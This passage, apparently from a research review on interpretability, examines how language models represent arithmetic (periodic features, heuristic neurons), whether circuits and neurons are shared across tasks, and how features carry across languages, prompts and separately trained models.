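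These neurons may also supply the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find. In Llama models, a neuron's activation is a product of two matches with the residual stream. For 17 of the 28 neurons, one match responds mainly to the starting time in the clock task and the other mainly to the interval. One neuron combines a match for hours divisible by 5 with a match for intervals that leave remainder 1 when divided by 5. The cosine and sine formulas require this kind of multiplication, of a periodic function of one number by a periodic function of the other. In plain addition, however, both matches respond to both numbers, so the explanation fits clock times better.

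This fits the definition of a shared mechanism well, because the same neurons do the same computation in four tasks and disabling them damages all four. The model also uses the mechanism when the questions are worded differently, but less reliably. Changing the clock question to ask about the time of a flight lowered accuracy from 93% to 39%, and disabling the 28 neurons lowered it further to 23%.

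### Sums in symbols, words and Python

A model that can add may still fail because it does not identify what to add. Naganna and colleagues studied this using the heuristic neurons of Llama-3-8B, by writing the same problems as symbols, short stories and Python code. The format particularly affected multiplication, where the model got 97% of 2,520 problems right in Python, 75% in symbols and 65% in stories.

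The researchers found problems that the model solved in one format but failed in another. For each, they copied the activations of the common neurons, those that ranked highly in all three formats, from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the activations of roughly the top 50 common neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions they tested, and 80–85% of the failed multiplications. Results for division varied more. Copying the activations of the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none of the failures.

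Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats use one arithmetic circuit in different states of activation. That is probably right, but the repairs do not quite establish it. They copied activations from layer 16 onwards, and a probe can already identify the answer in the residual stream from layer 19, so some of the copied neurons may have carried a finished answer into the failed run. The experiment shows that the formats share neurons that deliver the answer, but not how much of the calculation they share. Copying only layers 16 to 18 would be a stricter test.

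The neuron labels give some further support. For addition, 54% of the labeled common neurons implemented the same types of rule in all three formats, compared with about 5% if the labels were shuffled. For the other operations the figure was 20–25%, so many neurons behave somewhat differently across formats.

The formats probably differ most in how the numbers reach the arithmetic neurons. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) prevented the tokens in Llama-3-8B from exchanging information about the particular problem for nearly half the layers, let the last token collect the numbers during two layers, and made it finish alone. For sums of three numbers, this restricted model still gave 99.5% of the full model's correct answers. It kept 85% for sums of two numbers and 71% for products. But Naganna and colleagues report that this route fails for stories and code, which seem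 to need extra parts to find the numbers and the operation. If those parts fail, the arithmetic neurons receive the wrong input, and a later repair would produce the right answer.

### Rough size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The evidence so far comes from small open models, but Lindsey and colleagues traced how a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. One path combines a feature for "about 36 plus about 60" with other rough information to estimate a sum near 92. Another path computes the last digit, 5, and the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95.

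The division of labour resembles that between large and small circles. A large circle, or the straight line in the helix, gives the approximate size of the sum, and the circles of period 2, 5 and 10 give its last digit. In both cases the approximate size only has to be accurate to within 5, because a larger error would make the answer wrong by 10.

Haiku also uses these parts outside explicit sums. The 6-plus-9 feature that helps to predict journal years and the times of astronomical observations also responds in a table of business costs, where each row is $8,970 more than the last. The model can also use the result as an intermediate step. In the Python expression (4 + 5) \* 3, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9, but other features detect that a multiplication follows, and the model uses the 9 to reach 27.

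Lindsey and colleagues' method makes it hard to tell whether the model uses a table, with entries like the 6-plus-9 feature, or a rotation. They replaced the model's MLP neurons with a dictionary of 30 million features, of which only a few are active at once. Such a dictionary would tend to divide a smooth circle into separate pieces, such as "ends in 5" and "ends in 6", so its features could look like a table even if the model adds by rotation.

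The digit groups that Baeumel and colleagues identified in Llama3-8B suggest another division, into units, tens and hundreds. They found similar groups in Llama3-70B, OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B, even though Gemma, unlike the others, receives numbers one digit at a time. The units group could be another description of the neurons with periods 2, 5 and 10. The tens group has no such counterpart, because the circle of period 100 represents the tens and units together. Rotation on this circle has the advantage that it doesn't need to carry a 1 from the units to the tens. For example, 47 + 38 is 169.2° + 136.8° = 306°, the position of 85.

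### Are the rules of thumb parts of one procedure?

Nikankin and colleagues' method would classify a neuron that fires when the sum is even as a remainder heuristic, while Feucht and colleagues' account would treat it as part of the circle of period 2. The heuristics may therefore be the parts of one distributed addition procedure.

This would explain several puzzling facts. A neuron whose activity rises and falls smoothly with period 10 might fire most on sums that end in 8, but also somewhat on those that end in 7 and 9. The label "ends in 8" would fit it only roughly, which may be why heuristic neurons so often miss cases that their rule covers. Disabling one group of neurons would make the answer less precise without destroying it. It would also make sense for the same neurons to be used in stories, code and calendars, because a circuit for adding remainders does not depend on what the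 numbers refer to.

Some neurons don't fit this account. One of Nikankin and colleagues' neurons fires on results divisible by 8, and 8 is not among the periods that Feucht and colleagues found. Another fires on differences between 150 and 180. A neuron that depended only on the circle of period 100 would fire equally on differences between 50 and 80, so this one must also use information about overall size. The straight line in the helix could provide that information, but nobody has shown that it does. The heuristic study also needed about 3,200 neurons for each operation, whereas the addition mechanism in layer 18 has 28. Most plausibly, addition relies on an organised core and many less regular neurons, some of which may correct the core's errors.

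Multiplication is harder to explain this way, because adding angles does not multiply numbers. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests, the helix did better than nine general-purpose directions for addition and subtraction, but worse for whole-number division and for multiplication by 1.5. A network can reduce multiplication to addition by using logarithms, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found a small transformer that does this for multiplication modulo a prime. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Earlier researchers had analysed such networks using the circles that suit addition and found what looked like a dense mixture of every frequency, but the same kind of network is simple in coordinates that suit multiplication. Researchers should therefore be careful about inferring a bag of heuristics from untidy neurons, because a network can look disorganised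 when it is described in the wrong terms. Language models may not multiply in this way, though, since ordinary products do not wrap round at a prime.

These experiments also leave long numbers mostly untested, because nearly all of them used numbers that fit into a single token. A longer number occupies several tokens, so the model has to combine the results for different parts of the number, which circles of period 100 or less cannot do alone.

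Researchers could test between the two readings by replacing the neurons with the formula. Nanda and colleagues did this with their small network's output, and its performance improved. Kantamneni and Tegmark tried something similar in GPT-J, substituting smooth periodic functions for the inputs to the most important neurons, and kept about 75% of the performance. To investigate the missing quarter, researchers could fit the functions to half of all sums and see where the model fails on the other half and on calendar questions. If the model uses one noisy procedure, failures should increase gradually, for instance as the numbers get larger. If it uses many separate rules, failures should cluster around the sums for which individual neurons depart from the formula.

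A second experiment would test whether Llama chooses the tens digit separately or picks the number of about the right size that has the right last digit. Baeumel and colleagues turned 578 into 573 by swapping neurons, but that result fits both possibilities because 573 and 583 are equally close to 578. If they instead patched in the units neurons from a sum ending in 1, the answer should be 571 if Llama chooses the tens digit separately, and 581 if it combines rough size with the last digit. Their published averages are consistent with either. In Llama3-8B, swapping the units neurons lowered the probability of the original sum by 79 percentage points. Of those points, 49 went to answers that mixed the digits of the two sums, and 30 went to other numbers, which might include ones like 581.

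## Do different tasks run on the same parts of the model?

Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons for sums, months and clock times, but all of these tasks involve adding. A harder test of general machinery is whether a model also uses the same parts for tasks with less in common, such as adding two numbers and judging how a person feels.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) made an early claim of reuse, based on two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, a small older model. One task was to complete sentences like "Anna and Tom met before Anna gave the keys to" with the right name. The other was to give the colour of one object from a list. The circuits for the two tasks shared 78% of their attention heads.

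Li and Subramani (2026) argue in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that this finding has two possible explanations. The tasks may share an algorithm, since both require picking one of several items in the prompt. Or the shared heads may be needed for every task, and so would appear in almost any circuit. Researchers can distinguish these explanations only by including unrelated tasks in the comparison.

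### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani studied five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean expressions such as "true and (false or true)", the name task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easier and a harder set of school science questions.

Patching every neuron separately would take too long, so researchers usually estimate the effect. They run the model on a prompt and on a slightly altered prompt with a different answer, and compute a score for each part:

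score = (activation on the original − activation on the altered prompt) × gradient

The gradient is how much the output would change per unit of activation. Suppose a neuron has activation 3 on "the keys on the table" and 1 on "the key on the table", and each unit of activation raises the output for "are" relative to "is" by 0.2. Its score is the difference in activation times the gradient, or 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron that detects the plural but has no effect on the verb scores zero. Li and Subramani used two refinements of this method, EAP-IG and RelP.

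For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they took the top-scoring 10% of parts as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of these. They then measured two properties:

consistency = average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit

specificity gap = accuracy lost on a task after ablating its own circuit − average accuracy lost on it after ablating another task's circuit

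Suppose ablating the addition circuit lowers the model's addition score by 60 points, and ablating one of the other five circuits lowers it by 58 points on average. The gap is 2 points, so the addition circuit is barely specific to addition.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
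| Share of accuracy lost, beyond the loss from ablating random parts | 56% | 11% | 49% | 50% |

The model therefore uses the same whole components from example to example, but it also uses them for other tasks. The neurons it uses are specific to a task, but they are rarely the same from one example to the next.

The result for components is less surprising given what the circuits contain. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen of them were MLP blocks, which is half of the model's MLP blocks, and removing that many would disrupt almost any task. Gemma 2 2B is a more extreme case, because the circuit for an example has 24 components, nearly all of them MLP blocks, and the model has only 26 such blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks out of 26 share at least 22, which is a Jaccard overlap of 0.85 whatever the tasks are. Each block contains 9,216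 neurons, so two tasks could use the same block without sharing any neurons.

The other three shared components in Llama were attention heads. One attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text, which carries no information about the task. Another attended to the relevant parts of the prompt, such as the digits in a sum or the names in a sentence. That head is a better candidate for a general mechanism, although its attention pattern does not show what it contributes to the answer.

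Whole components can also be specific to a task. When Li and Subramani ablated the components in the addition circuit that were not in another task's circuit, the models lost 95% of their accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Addition was the only task that showed this pattern.

Narrow rules would explain why different sums seem to use different neurons, but a general procedure could produce the same low consistency. For example, a neuron that encodes whether the sum is odd or even would take part in every addition. Li and Subramani compared each sum with another chosen at random. In about half of these pairs, both answers are odd or both are even, so the neuron's activation does not change and its score is zero. It would barely reach the threshold for the task's circuit. The activation of a neuron that fires on multiples of 5 would differ in only 32% of pairs, so that neuron would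 fall below the threshold.

The name task shows another reason for low consistency. Ablating its neuron circuit did not reduce accuracy. Li and Subramani investigated this in Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Removing the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top features made the correct name far less likely. The recurring features probably represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary with the example. Overall, features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

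### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied neurons in six larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks: 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), 9 on physical reasoning and 9 on social reasoning. They chose these domains because the human brain appears to use a different network for each, though many of the individual tasks have not been tested in brain scans.

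For each task, the researchers scored every MLP neuron at the last token of the prompt and kept the top 0.1%. Tasks in the same domain had an average Jaccard overlap of 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. When an algorithm grouped the tasks by overlap alone, its groups closely matched the four domains.

To test whether the neurons affect the answers, the researchers ran the model on one task but gave another task's top neurons the activations they would have had on the altered version of the prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and 2.5 points when they did not.

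| Domain of the neurons | Points lost on other tasks in the domain | Points lost on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning dominates the average because its 20 tasks supply 190 of the 290 same-domain pairs. Weighting the four domains equally gives a loss of 19 points instead of 25.9. The difference between the two columns was not statistically significant for social reasoning.

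The losses are also large because the intervention supplies evidence for a wrong answer. Setting the neurons in Qwen2.5-32B to their average values instead reduced the loss within formal reasoning from 32.9 points to 8.0, and within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8. The domains remained distinct, but the model could evidently solve most of these problems without the neurons that ranked highest for them.

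Tasks in one domain also tend to have similar prompts, which might explain why they share neurons. Han and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on GPT-2 Small, which can do the language tasks but not the reasoning ones. This time the analysis separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other. This control is weaker than it looks because GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer for both versions of a reasoning problem, which left little difference to trace.

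As a more direct control, the researchers compared the prompts. Each of four measures of prompt similarity matched the domains less well than neuron overlap did, and the domain still helped to predict overlap after the researchers controlled for each measure. But they did not compare the answers. Arithmetic and many of the code tasks have numbers as answers, so some of the neurons these tasks share may simply promote numbers.

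### How much overlap would chance produce?

An overlap of 3.0% sounds negligible, but two random sets of this size would overlap far less. If a model has N neurons and each task uses a random fraction p of them, the two sets should share about p²N neurons. The number in either set is 2pN − p²N, so

chance Jaccard = p²N / (2pN − p²N) = p / (2 − p)

Mistral-Small-24B, for example, has about 1.31 million MLP neurons, so the top 0.1% for each task is a set of 1,311. Two random sets of that size would share one or two neurons, an overlap of 0.05% when measured as shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set. Tasks from different domains had an average overlap of 3.2%, or about 81 shared neurons, and tasks in the same domain had an overlap of 11.1%, or about 262. Tasks from different domains therefore share about 60 times as many neurons as chance would predict, but two tasks in the same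 domain still differ in 80% of their top neurons.

This chance baseline is low, because some neurons are much more likely than others to score highly on any task. For instance, the top neurons are concentrated in the middle and late layers. If only a tenth of all neurons could reach the top 0.1%, chance overlap would be 0.5%, and the 3.0% overlap between domains would be six times chance instead of 60.

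Han and colleagues repeated their analysis with other thresholds. The last column applies the formula above.

| Neurons kept | Overlap within a domain | Overlap between domains | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

At 5%, the domains are barely distinct, and they still overlap four times as much as expected by chance. The modular structure is therefore clearest among the highest-ranking neurons, and many neurons ranked just below them contribute to several domains.

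This also matters for attempts to disable one ability without harming others. In *RACE*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) rank neurons by how consistently they contribute to a domain such as code or mathematics. Some high-ranking neurons may support broad abilities, so an optional step excludes those that also rank highly in a reference domain. If suppressing the remaining neurons damages only the target domain, some of them must be specific to it, but this does not show how much of the model's ability in that domain depends on those neurons.

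### Where the two studies agree and differ

Most of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from whether they compare components or neurons. Li and Subramani found an average overlap of 0.56 between the component circuits of different tasks but very little between the neuron circuits, as in Han and colleagues' results.

The studies differ on related tasks. Addition and Boolean logic both count as formal reasoning, yet Li and Subramani found almost no neurons in common between them. One likely reason is that they counted a neuron only if it appeared in half of a task's examples, whereas Han and colleagues added up scores over all examples and so could include neurons that matter a great deal in only some of them. Another is that four of Li and Subramani's five models got only 57–72% of the Boolean problems right, when guessing would give 50%, so these models may not have had a mechanism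 for Boolean logic that addition could share.

The measured overlap also depends on which tasks are compared. Li and Subramani had only one pair of near-identical tasks, the two sets of science questions, and the neuron circuits for these overlapped by 35–56%. Han and colleagues had nine versions of arithmetic alone. Together, the results suggest that variants of one task share many of their most important neurons, different tasks in a domain share some, and unrelated tasks share a few.

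### Can a grammar circuit add?

Besides counting shared parts, researchers can test whether one task's circuit can do another task. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano did this in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (October 2026), using ten tasks and five models of up to 8 billion parameters. Each circuit consisted of the top 2.5% of connections between components. They ran the model on one task, left the connections in another task's circuit alone, and replaced the signals on all other connections with those from an altered prompt. They then measured faithfulness, where 1 means the circuit favours the right answer as strongly as the whole model does. The table gives some results for Qwen3-8B.

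| Source of the circuit | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Writing a sum out in words | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 |
| Writing a sum out in words | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 |

Kisako and colleagues conclude that language and arithmetic use largely separate circuits. The circuits for sums written in digits and sums written in words are almost interchangeable, so the arithmetic circuit does not depend much on how the numbers are written. However, the arithmetic circuit does not work for subject–verb agreement.

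The evidence is weaker in the opposite direction. In Qwen, the agreement circuit reaches 0.24 on sums, which is 40% of what the arithmetic circuit achieves. In Gemma-2-2B, it reaches only 0.02. Testing a random set of connections of the same size would show whether the Qwen figure reflects real sharing or a score that is easy to reach. Kisako and colleagues warn that a few important connections may serve several tasks, so two circuits can have little overlap without being independent.

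The circuit for writing out a sum reaches 0.48 on calculating a sum, even though writing it out requires no calculation. Circuit size seems to partly explain this. Reducing each circuit to the fewest connections that gave a faithfulness of 0.85 on its own task made the writing-out circuits less useful for other tasks.

Kisako and colleagues also tested whether models have a general mechanism for nested structure. One task asked which part of an expression such as 6 + 2 \* 5 to calculate first, and another asked for the main word of the smallest phrase in sentences such as "many students study". In Qwen3-8B, the expression circuit scored 0.14 on sentences and the sentence circuit scored 0.18 on expressions, compared with 0.69 and 0.57 for the tasks' own circuits. The arithmetic circuit did only slightly better on the expression question (0.36) than the subject–verb circuit (0.31). The model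 apparently does not rely on the same mechanism to calculate as it does to answer questions about the order of operations. The researchers suggest that it may compute several terms at once, or use a bag of heuristics.

### Two dimensions for logic

A mechanism need not coincide with any set of neurons or components. Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, looked instead for the smallest set of directions in the residual stream that a model needs for simple logical inferences. A typical problem gives the premises "The desk is pink" and "If the desk is cool, then it is pink", and asks whether it follows that the desk is cool. (It does not.)

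The method replaces the state h in one layer with

h′ = μ + UUᵀ(h − μ)

where μ is the average state on unrelated text and the columns of U are the chosen directions. This keeps the variation along those directions and removes everything else. The researchers trained U so that the model's output on logic problems changed as little as possible, and then tried the reverse, removing only these directions.

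Two directions out of 4,096 were enough in layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, and one out of 3,840 was enough in layer 21 of Gemma-4-12B. Removing them reduced average accuracy on the logic problems from 99% to 51%, roughly chance, but hardly affected accuracy on factual questions, word recall or multiplication. Keeping only these directions had the opposite effect. The results were similar for problems with nonsense words and for phrasings that the researchers had not used to train U.

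Kean and Boix-Adsera regard this as evidence of a localised core machinery for logic. A more modest interpretation is that the directions hold only the model's verdict on whether an argument is valid. A model needs only one direction to represent that verdict, however many parts it uses to reach it. The chosen layers are also close to where a probe can first detect validity reliably, and earlier layers needed more directions. The experiment therefore shows that the model keeps the verdict apart from the information it needs for other tasks, but not that it reaches the verdict with separate machinery.

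A small subspace can be misleading. At the last layer tested in Qwen, the "logic" directions controlled which label the model produced. The model had to answer the logic problems with "1" or "2", and removing these directions reduced accuracy to 0% on factual questions with the same labels, but did not affect the same questions with the labels "A" and "B". Control over labels cannot explain the results from layer 22, where the model could still answer factual questions with "1" and "2" after the removal. Removing the middle-layer directions did impair performance on a separate test of multi-step deduction, so different logic tasks may share them.

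### When several circuits fit the same behaviour

All these comparisons assume that each task has one circuit to compare. Li and Subramani's results cast doubt on that. Their two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, selected neuron circuits for the same task with an average overlap of only 0.16, yet ablating either circuit lowered accuracy by about half of the model's original accuracy more than ablating random neurons did. For components, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The choice of method therefore changed the component circuit more than the choice of task did. RelP may be the worse method for components, since ablating its circuits there did not do much more damage than ablating random ones. That can't explain the low overlap for neurons, because ablating either method's neuron circuit did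 far more damage than ablating random neurons.

This is a problem of identifiability, meaning the evidence fits more than one explanation equally well. Redundancy can cause it. Suppose three neurons, A, B and C, each add 1 to the score of the right answer, and the model answers correctly if the total is at least 2. Then any two of them form a complete circuit. If a method finds A and B for addition and B and C for dates, the measured overlap is one third, even though both tasks use all three neurons in the same way. Backup attention heads are an example of this redundancy in real models.

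The same difficulty arises with algorithms. Suppose a network outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It may compute "at least one, but not both", or it may compute "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both give the same outputs, so researchers can tell them apart only by their intermediate steps. Patching can test for these steps, but researchers first have to find where the network represents them. If their search can apply any function to the activations, it could seem to find either algorithm, because the activations usually still contain the inputs and the function can compute the missing steps from them. Feucht and colleagues reduced this risk by limiting the search to a few linear directions.

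A overlap score can give researchers a reason to look for a shared mechanism, but it cannot establish one. The score can be high because every task needs the same large blocks, or low because two methods identified different halves of a redundant mechanism. A stronger test is to move activations between tasks, as Feucht and colleagues did with months and sums. For example, researchers could record the activations of the neurons that arithmetic and code tasks share in Han and colleagues' models while the model processes "12 + 7 =", then insert them while it processes a program that should print 48. If the model then predicts 19, the shared neurons carry the result of a calculation in both tasks. If it only becomes more likely to predict some number, they probably just promote numbers.

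## Features shared across languages, prompts and models

Researchers call features "universal" in two senses. In the first, a single model uses the same feature in many contexts, for instance for the same idea in French and in Chinese. In the second, known as feature universality, separately trained models learn the same features. Only the first bears directly on whether different tasks share mechanisms. Two models trained on similar text could learn the same narrow heuristics, even the same neuron for subtractions whose results lie between 150 and 180, without either learning a general procedure.

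### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Much of the evidence for both claims comes from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. If the model's state at one position is the vector h, the autoencoder computes a strength zᵢ for every feature, most of them zero, and rebuilds the state as ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b. Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i and b is a constant vector. Training minimises

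loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt state. The second penalises active features, and α sets the size of the penalty. Many recent versions drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features. For example, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) describes GPT-2's residual stream with 16,384 features, of which at most 64 can be active at a time.

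This objective rewards describing the state accurately and economically. It does not depend on what the model later does with that state, so a feature may describe the activations well without being a unit the model uses. If several dictionaries describe the activations about equally well, the random initialization can determine which one the autoencoder learns.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

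Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They analyzed the model with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce the outputs of the MLP blocks instead of the model's internal state. In all three languages, features for smallness and for opposites activated features for largeness. Other features detected the language from cues such as an opening quotation mark in French text, and selected the word in that language.

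The researchers then replaced each part of this computation separately.

| Part | Replacement | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Synonym features from an English prompt, in place of the antonym features | A synonym of "small" in the language of the question |
| Operand | Heat features from an English prompt, in place of the smallness features | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the question |
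| Language | Features that detect a different language | The opposite of "small" in that other language |

The first two swaps are the most informative, because features from an English prompt changed the answers to French and Chinese questions in the expected way. They also suggest that Haiku does not store "the opposite of small" as one indivisible entry. Haiku could still look up each adjective's opposite in a table that all languages share, so the experiment supports sharing across languages but does not show how general the method for finding opposites is.

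However, the synonym features had to be six times as strong as normal, although they began to change the answer at about the same strength in each language. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 influenced all three answers enough to remain in the simplified circuits. The antonym features also worked partly by changing where attention heads attended, an effect the method could not trace.

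To measure how common such features are, Lindsey and colleagues had Claude translate paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese. For each pair of translations, they listed the features active anywhere in each text and calculated the Jaccard overlap of the two lists. They used unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages as a baseline. Overlap was low in the first and last layers, which process particular input and output words, and high in the middle. According to Anthropic's summary, Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model did. The difference between the models was especially large when Chinese was compared with English or French, which use a different script.

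Longer texts had higher overlap, so stray activations might have been inflating the scores. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, tested this by comparing single sentences. When one paragraph was the French translation of an English one, their last sentences shared more features than their first sentences did. When the paragraphs were unrelated, their last sentences shared fewer. Stray activations should not depend on whether the paragraphs have the same meaning, so the model probably builds up a more specific representation of the content as it reads. The researchers call this result preliminary.

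### Shared features without a dominant language

In Haiku, the multilingual features for largeness have stronger direct effects on English words than on words in other languages, which makes English the default output. This could suggest that the seemingly shared representation is really English, and that the model translates other languages into it because most of its training text was English.

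Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. They trained four small 12-layer models on web text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The share of English ranged from 90% down to 20%, where all five languages were equally common. They also trained a further model without any English.

The researchers measured how evenly each feature's activity was spread over the languages:

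score = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₅ log p₅) / log 5

where p₁ to p₅ are the shares of the feature's active text sequences that come from each language. A feature that responds to one language scores 0, and one that responds equally to all five scores 1. If a feature responds equally to French and German and never to the others, its score is log 2 / log 5, or 0.43.

In every mixture, the scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output. The model without English showed the same pattern, peaking in layers 5 and 6, so a shared representation does not require English or any other dominant language. Harrasse and colleagues also traced individual answers and again found multilingual groups of features in the middle layers, but the circuits for determiners (words such as "the") were largely specific to one language. The researchers could also change the output language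 by suppressing a few features for one language in the last layers and activating those for another.

A high score shows only that a feature is active in many languages, so a feature for full stops would score highly too. Harrasse and colleagues also conclude that the shared space is a property of the architecture, which goes beyond their evidence. In their four-layer models, all layers had similar scores. The researchers suggest that these models were too small for the pattern to emerge, but they had trained them on simple stories instead of web text, so the data may be part of the reason.

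Shared features do not guarantee equal performance across languages. The researchers had balanced the tokenizer across the five languages, but it still often broke Arabic words into small fragments, which the model used its first few layers to reassemble. A model may therefore have a shared mechanism for a task and still do worse in Arabic because the words reach that mechanism late or poorly reassembled.

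### The same task as an instruction and as examples

Changing the wording of a request can affect a model's accuracy as much as changing the language. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at finding opposites of the same words varied by up to a factor of four depending on the prompt. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the model uses different mechanisms for different prompts. They compared prompts that give an instruction, such as "The capital city of Japan is", with prompts that give examples, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:".

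Yang and colleagues looked for attention heads whose output describes the task, which they call lexical task heads. Researchers can translate a head's output into tokens, as they can with neurons. One lexical task head, in layer 16 of the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, promotes "cities" for both prompts about Japan. A head qualified for a style of prompt if its top ten tokens included at least one word describing the task in at least 10% of the prompts.

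Across 17 simple tasks, an average of 73% of a task's lexical task heads served both instruction and example prompts. The threshold of 10% is low, so this figure alone does not show that the heads do the same job in both. Yang and colleagues therefore averaged the heads' activations over many prompts, which removes information about particular countries, and patched them into the bare prompt "Japan:". Accuracy rose by similar amounts whether the activations came from instructions or examples. Activations from a related task, naming a country's currency, did not have this effect. Depending on the task, the patch recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, so for some tasks much of the information must reach the output another way.

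The strength of these heads also helps explain the model's failures. They were more active on prompts that the model answered correctly, and amplifying them corrected some of its wrong answers. In one example, the model should name Dodge as the maker of the "Bluesmobile" but instead gives the title of the film in which the car appears. Yang and colleagues attribute this error to the signal for "name the producer" being too weak to overcome an ordinary association.

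These heads identify the task, and other heads, which the researchers call retrieval heads, then supply the answer. The head that promotes "cities" for capitals also promotes "companies" when the question is who makes a car, so it may have one general function, naming the kind of answer needed. It would then be shared across tasks as well as prompts. Unrelated tasks mostly use different heads, however, and some representations of a task depend on the prompt. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work on function vectors, internal signals that trigger a task without naming it. These come from mostly different heads when the task is presented through instructions than when it is presented through examples.

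### Separately trained models

A circuit can be called universal if one model uses it across languages, or if separately trained models each develop it. *The Same but Different* reports both for English and Chinese. A multilingual model uses the same circuit for a grammatical process that both languages have, and adds language-specific parts for processes that only one of them has, such as certain word endings. The same circuit also appears in an English model and a Chinese model trained completely separately. Those models have no parts in common, so their similarity must have another cause, presumably that the same grammatical problem led training to the same solution twice.

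How far does such convergence go? Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, began with a case that should favour it, five GPT-2 models with the same design and the same training text but different random starting weights. They ran 100 million tokens through the models and correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the others. A neuron's score was

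excess correlation = average over the other models of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture of neurons)

A score near 1 means that each of the other models has a neuron that fires on the same inputs, and that random mixtures of neurons match much less well. Only 1.3% of the neurons in GPT-2 Medium and 4.2% in GPT-2 Small scored above 0.5. But the few universal neurons seem to matter. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that more than 80% of them stayed universal from one stage of training to the next, and that ablating them made the models' predictions significantly worse.

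Many of these neurons implement narrow rules. One fires if the previous token contains a comma, several respond to a single letter of the alphabet, and another lowers the probability of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years. Different training runs can therefore arrive at the same heuristics, so similarity between models is weak evidence that either one relies on shared mechanisms across its own tasks.

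Models can also share features because they descend from the same model. In *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a text model specialised in mathematics with a model that also processes images. They found that 74.5% of the neurons important for reasoning in either model were important in both. But both models descend from the Qwen2.5 language model, and the researchers compared neurons in corresponding positions, so the result mainly shows that later training preserved much of what the models already shared.

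A different approach is to describe several models with one dictionary of features. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) does this for Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 models, each with about a billion parameters. The models come from four developers and divide text into tokens differently, so the researchers first aligned stretches of the same text. All four models share one list of features, but each has its own encoder, which turns its activations into feature strengths, and its own decoder, which turns the strengths back into activations. For half of the training, the models jointly determine which features are active, and for the other half, one model determines this alone.

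Explained variance is the share of the variation in a model's activations that the autoencoder reproduces. With a shared dictionary, it averaged 0.803 when features were selected separately for each model, which is 96.6% of the 0.831 achieved with separate dictionaries. The shared dictionary also gave a higher correlation between the strengths of the same feature in two models reading the same text. This correlation was 1.8 times as high as when the researchers trained separate dictionaries and matched their features afterwards.

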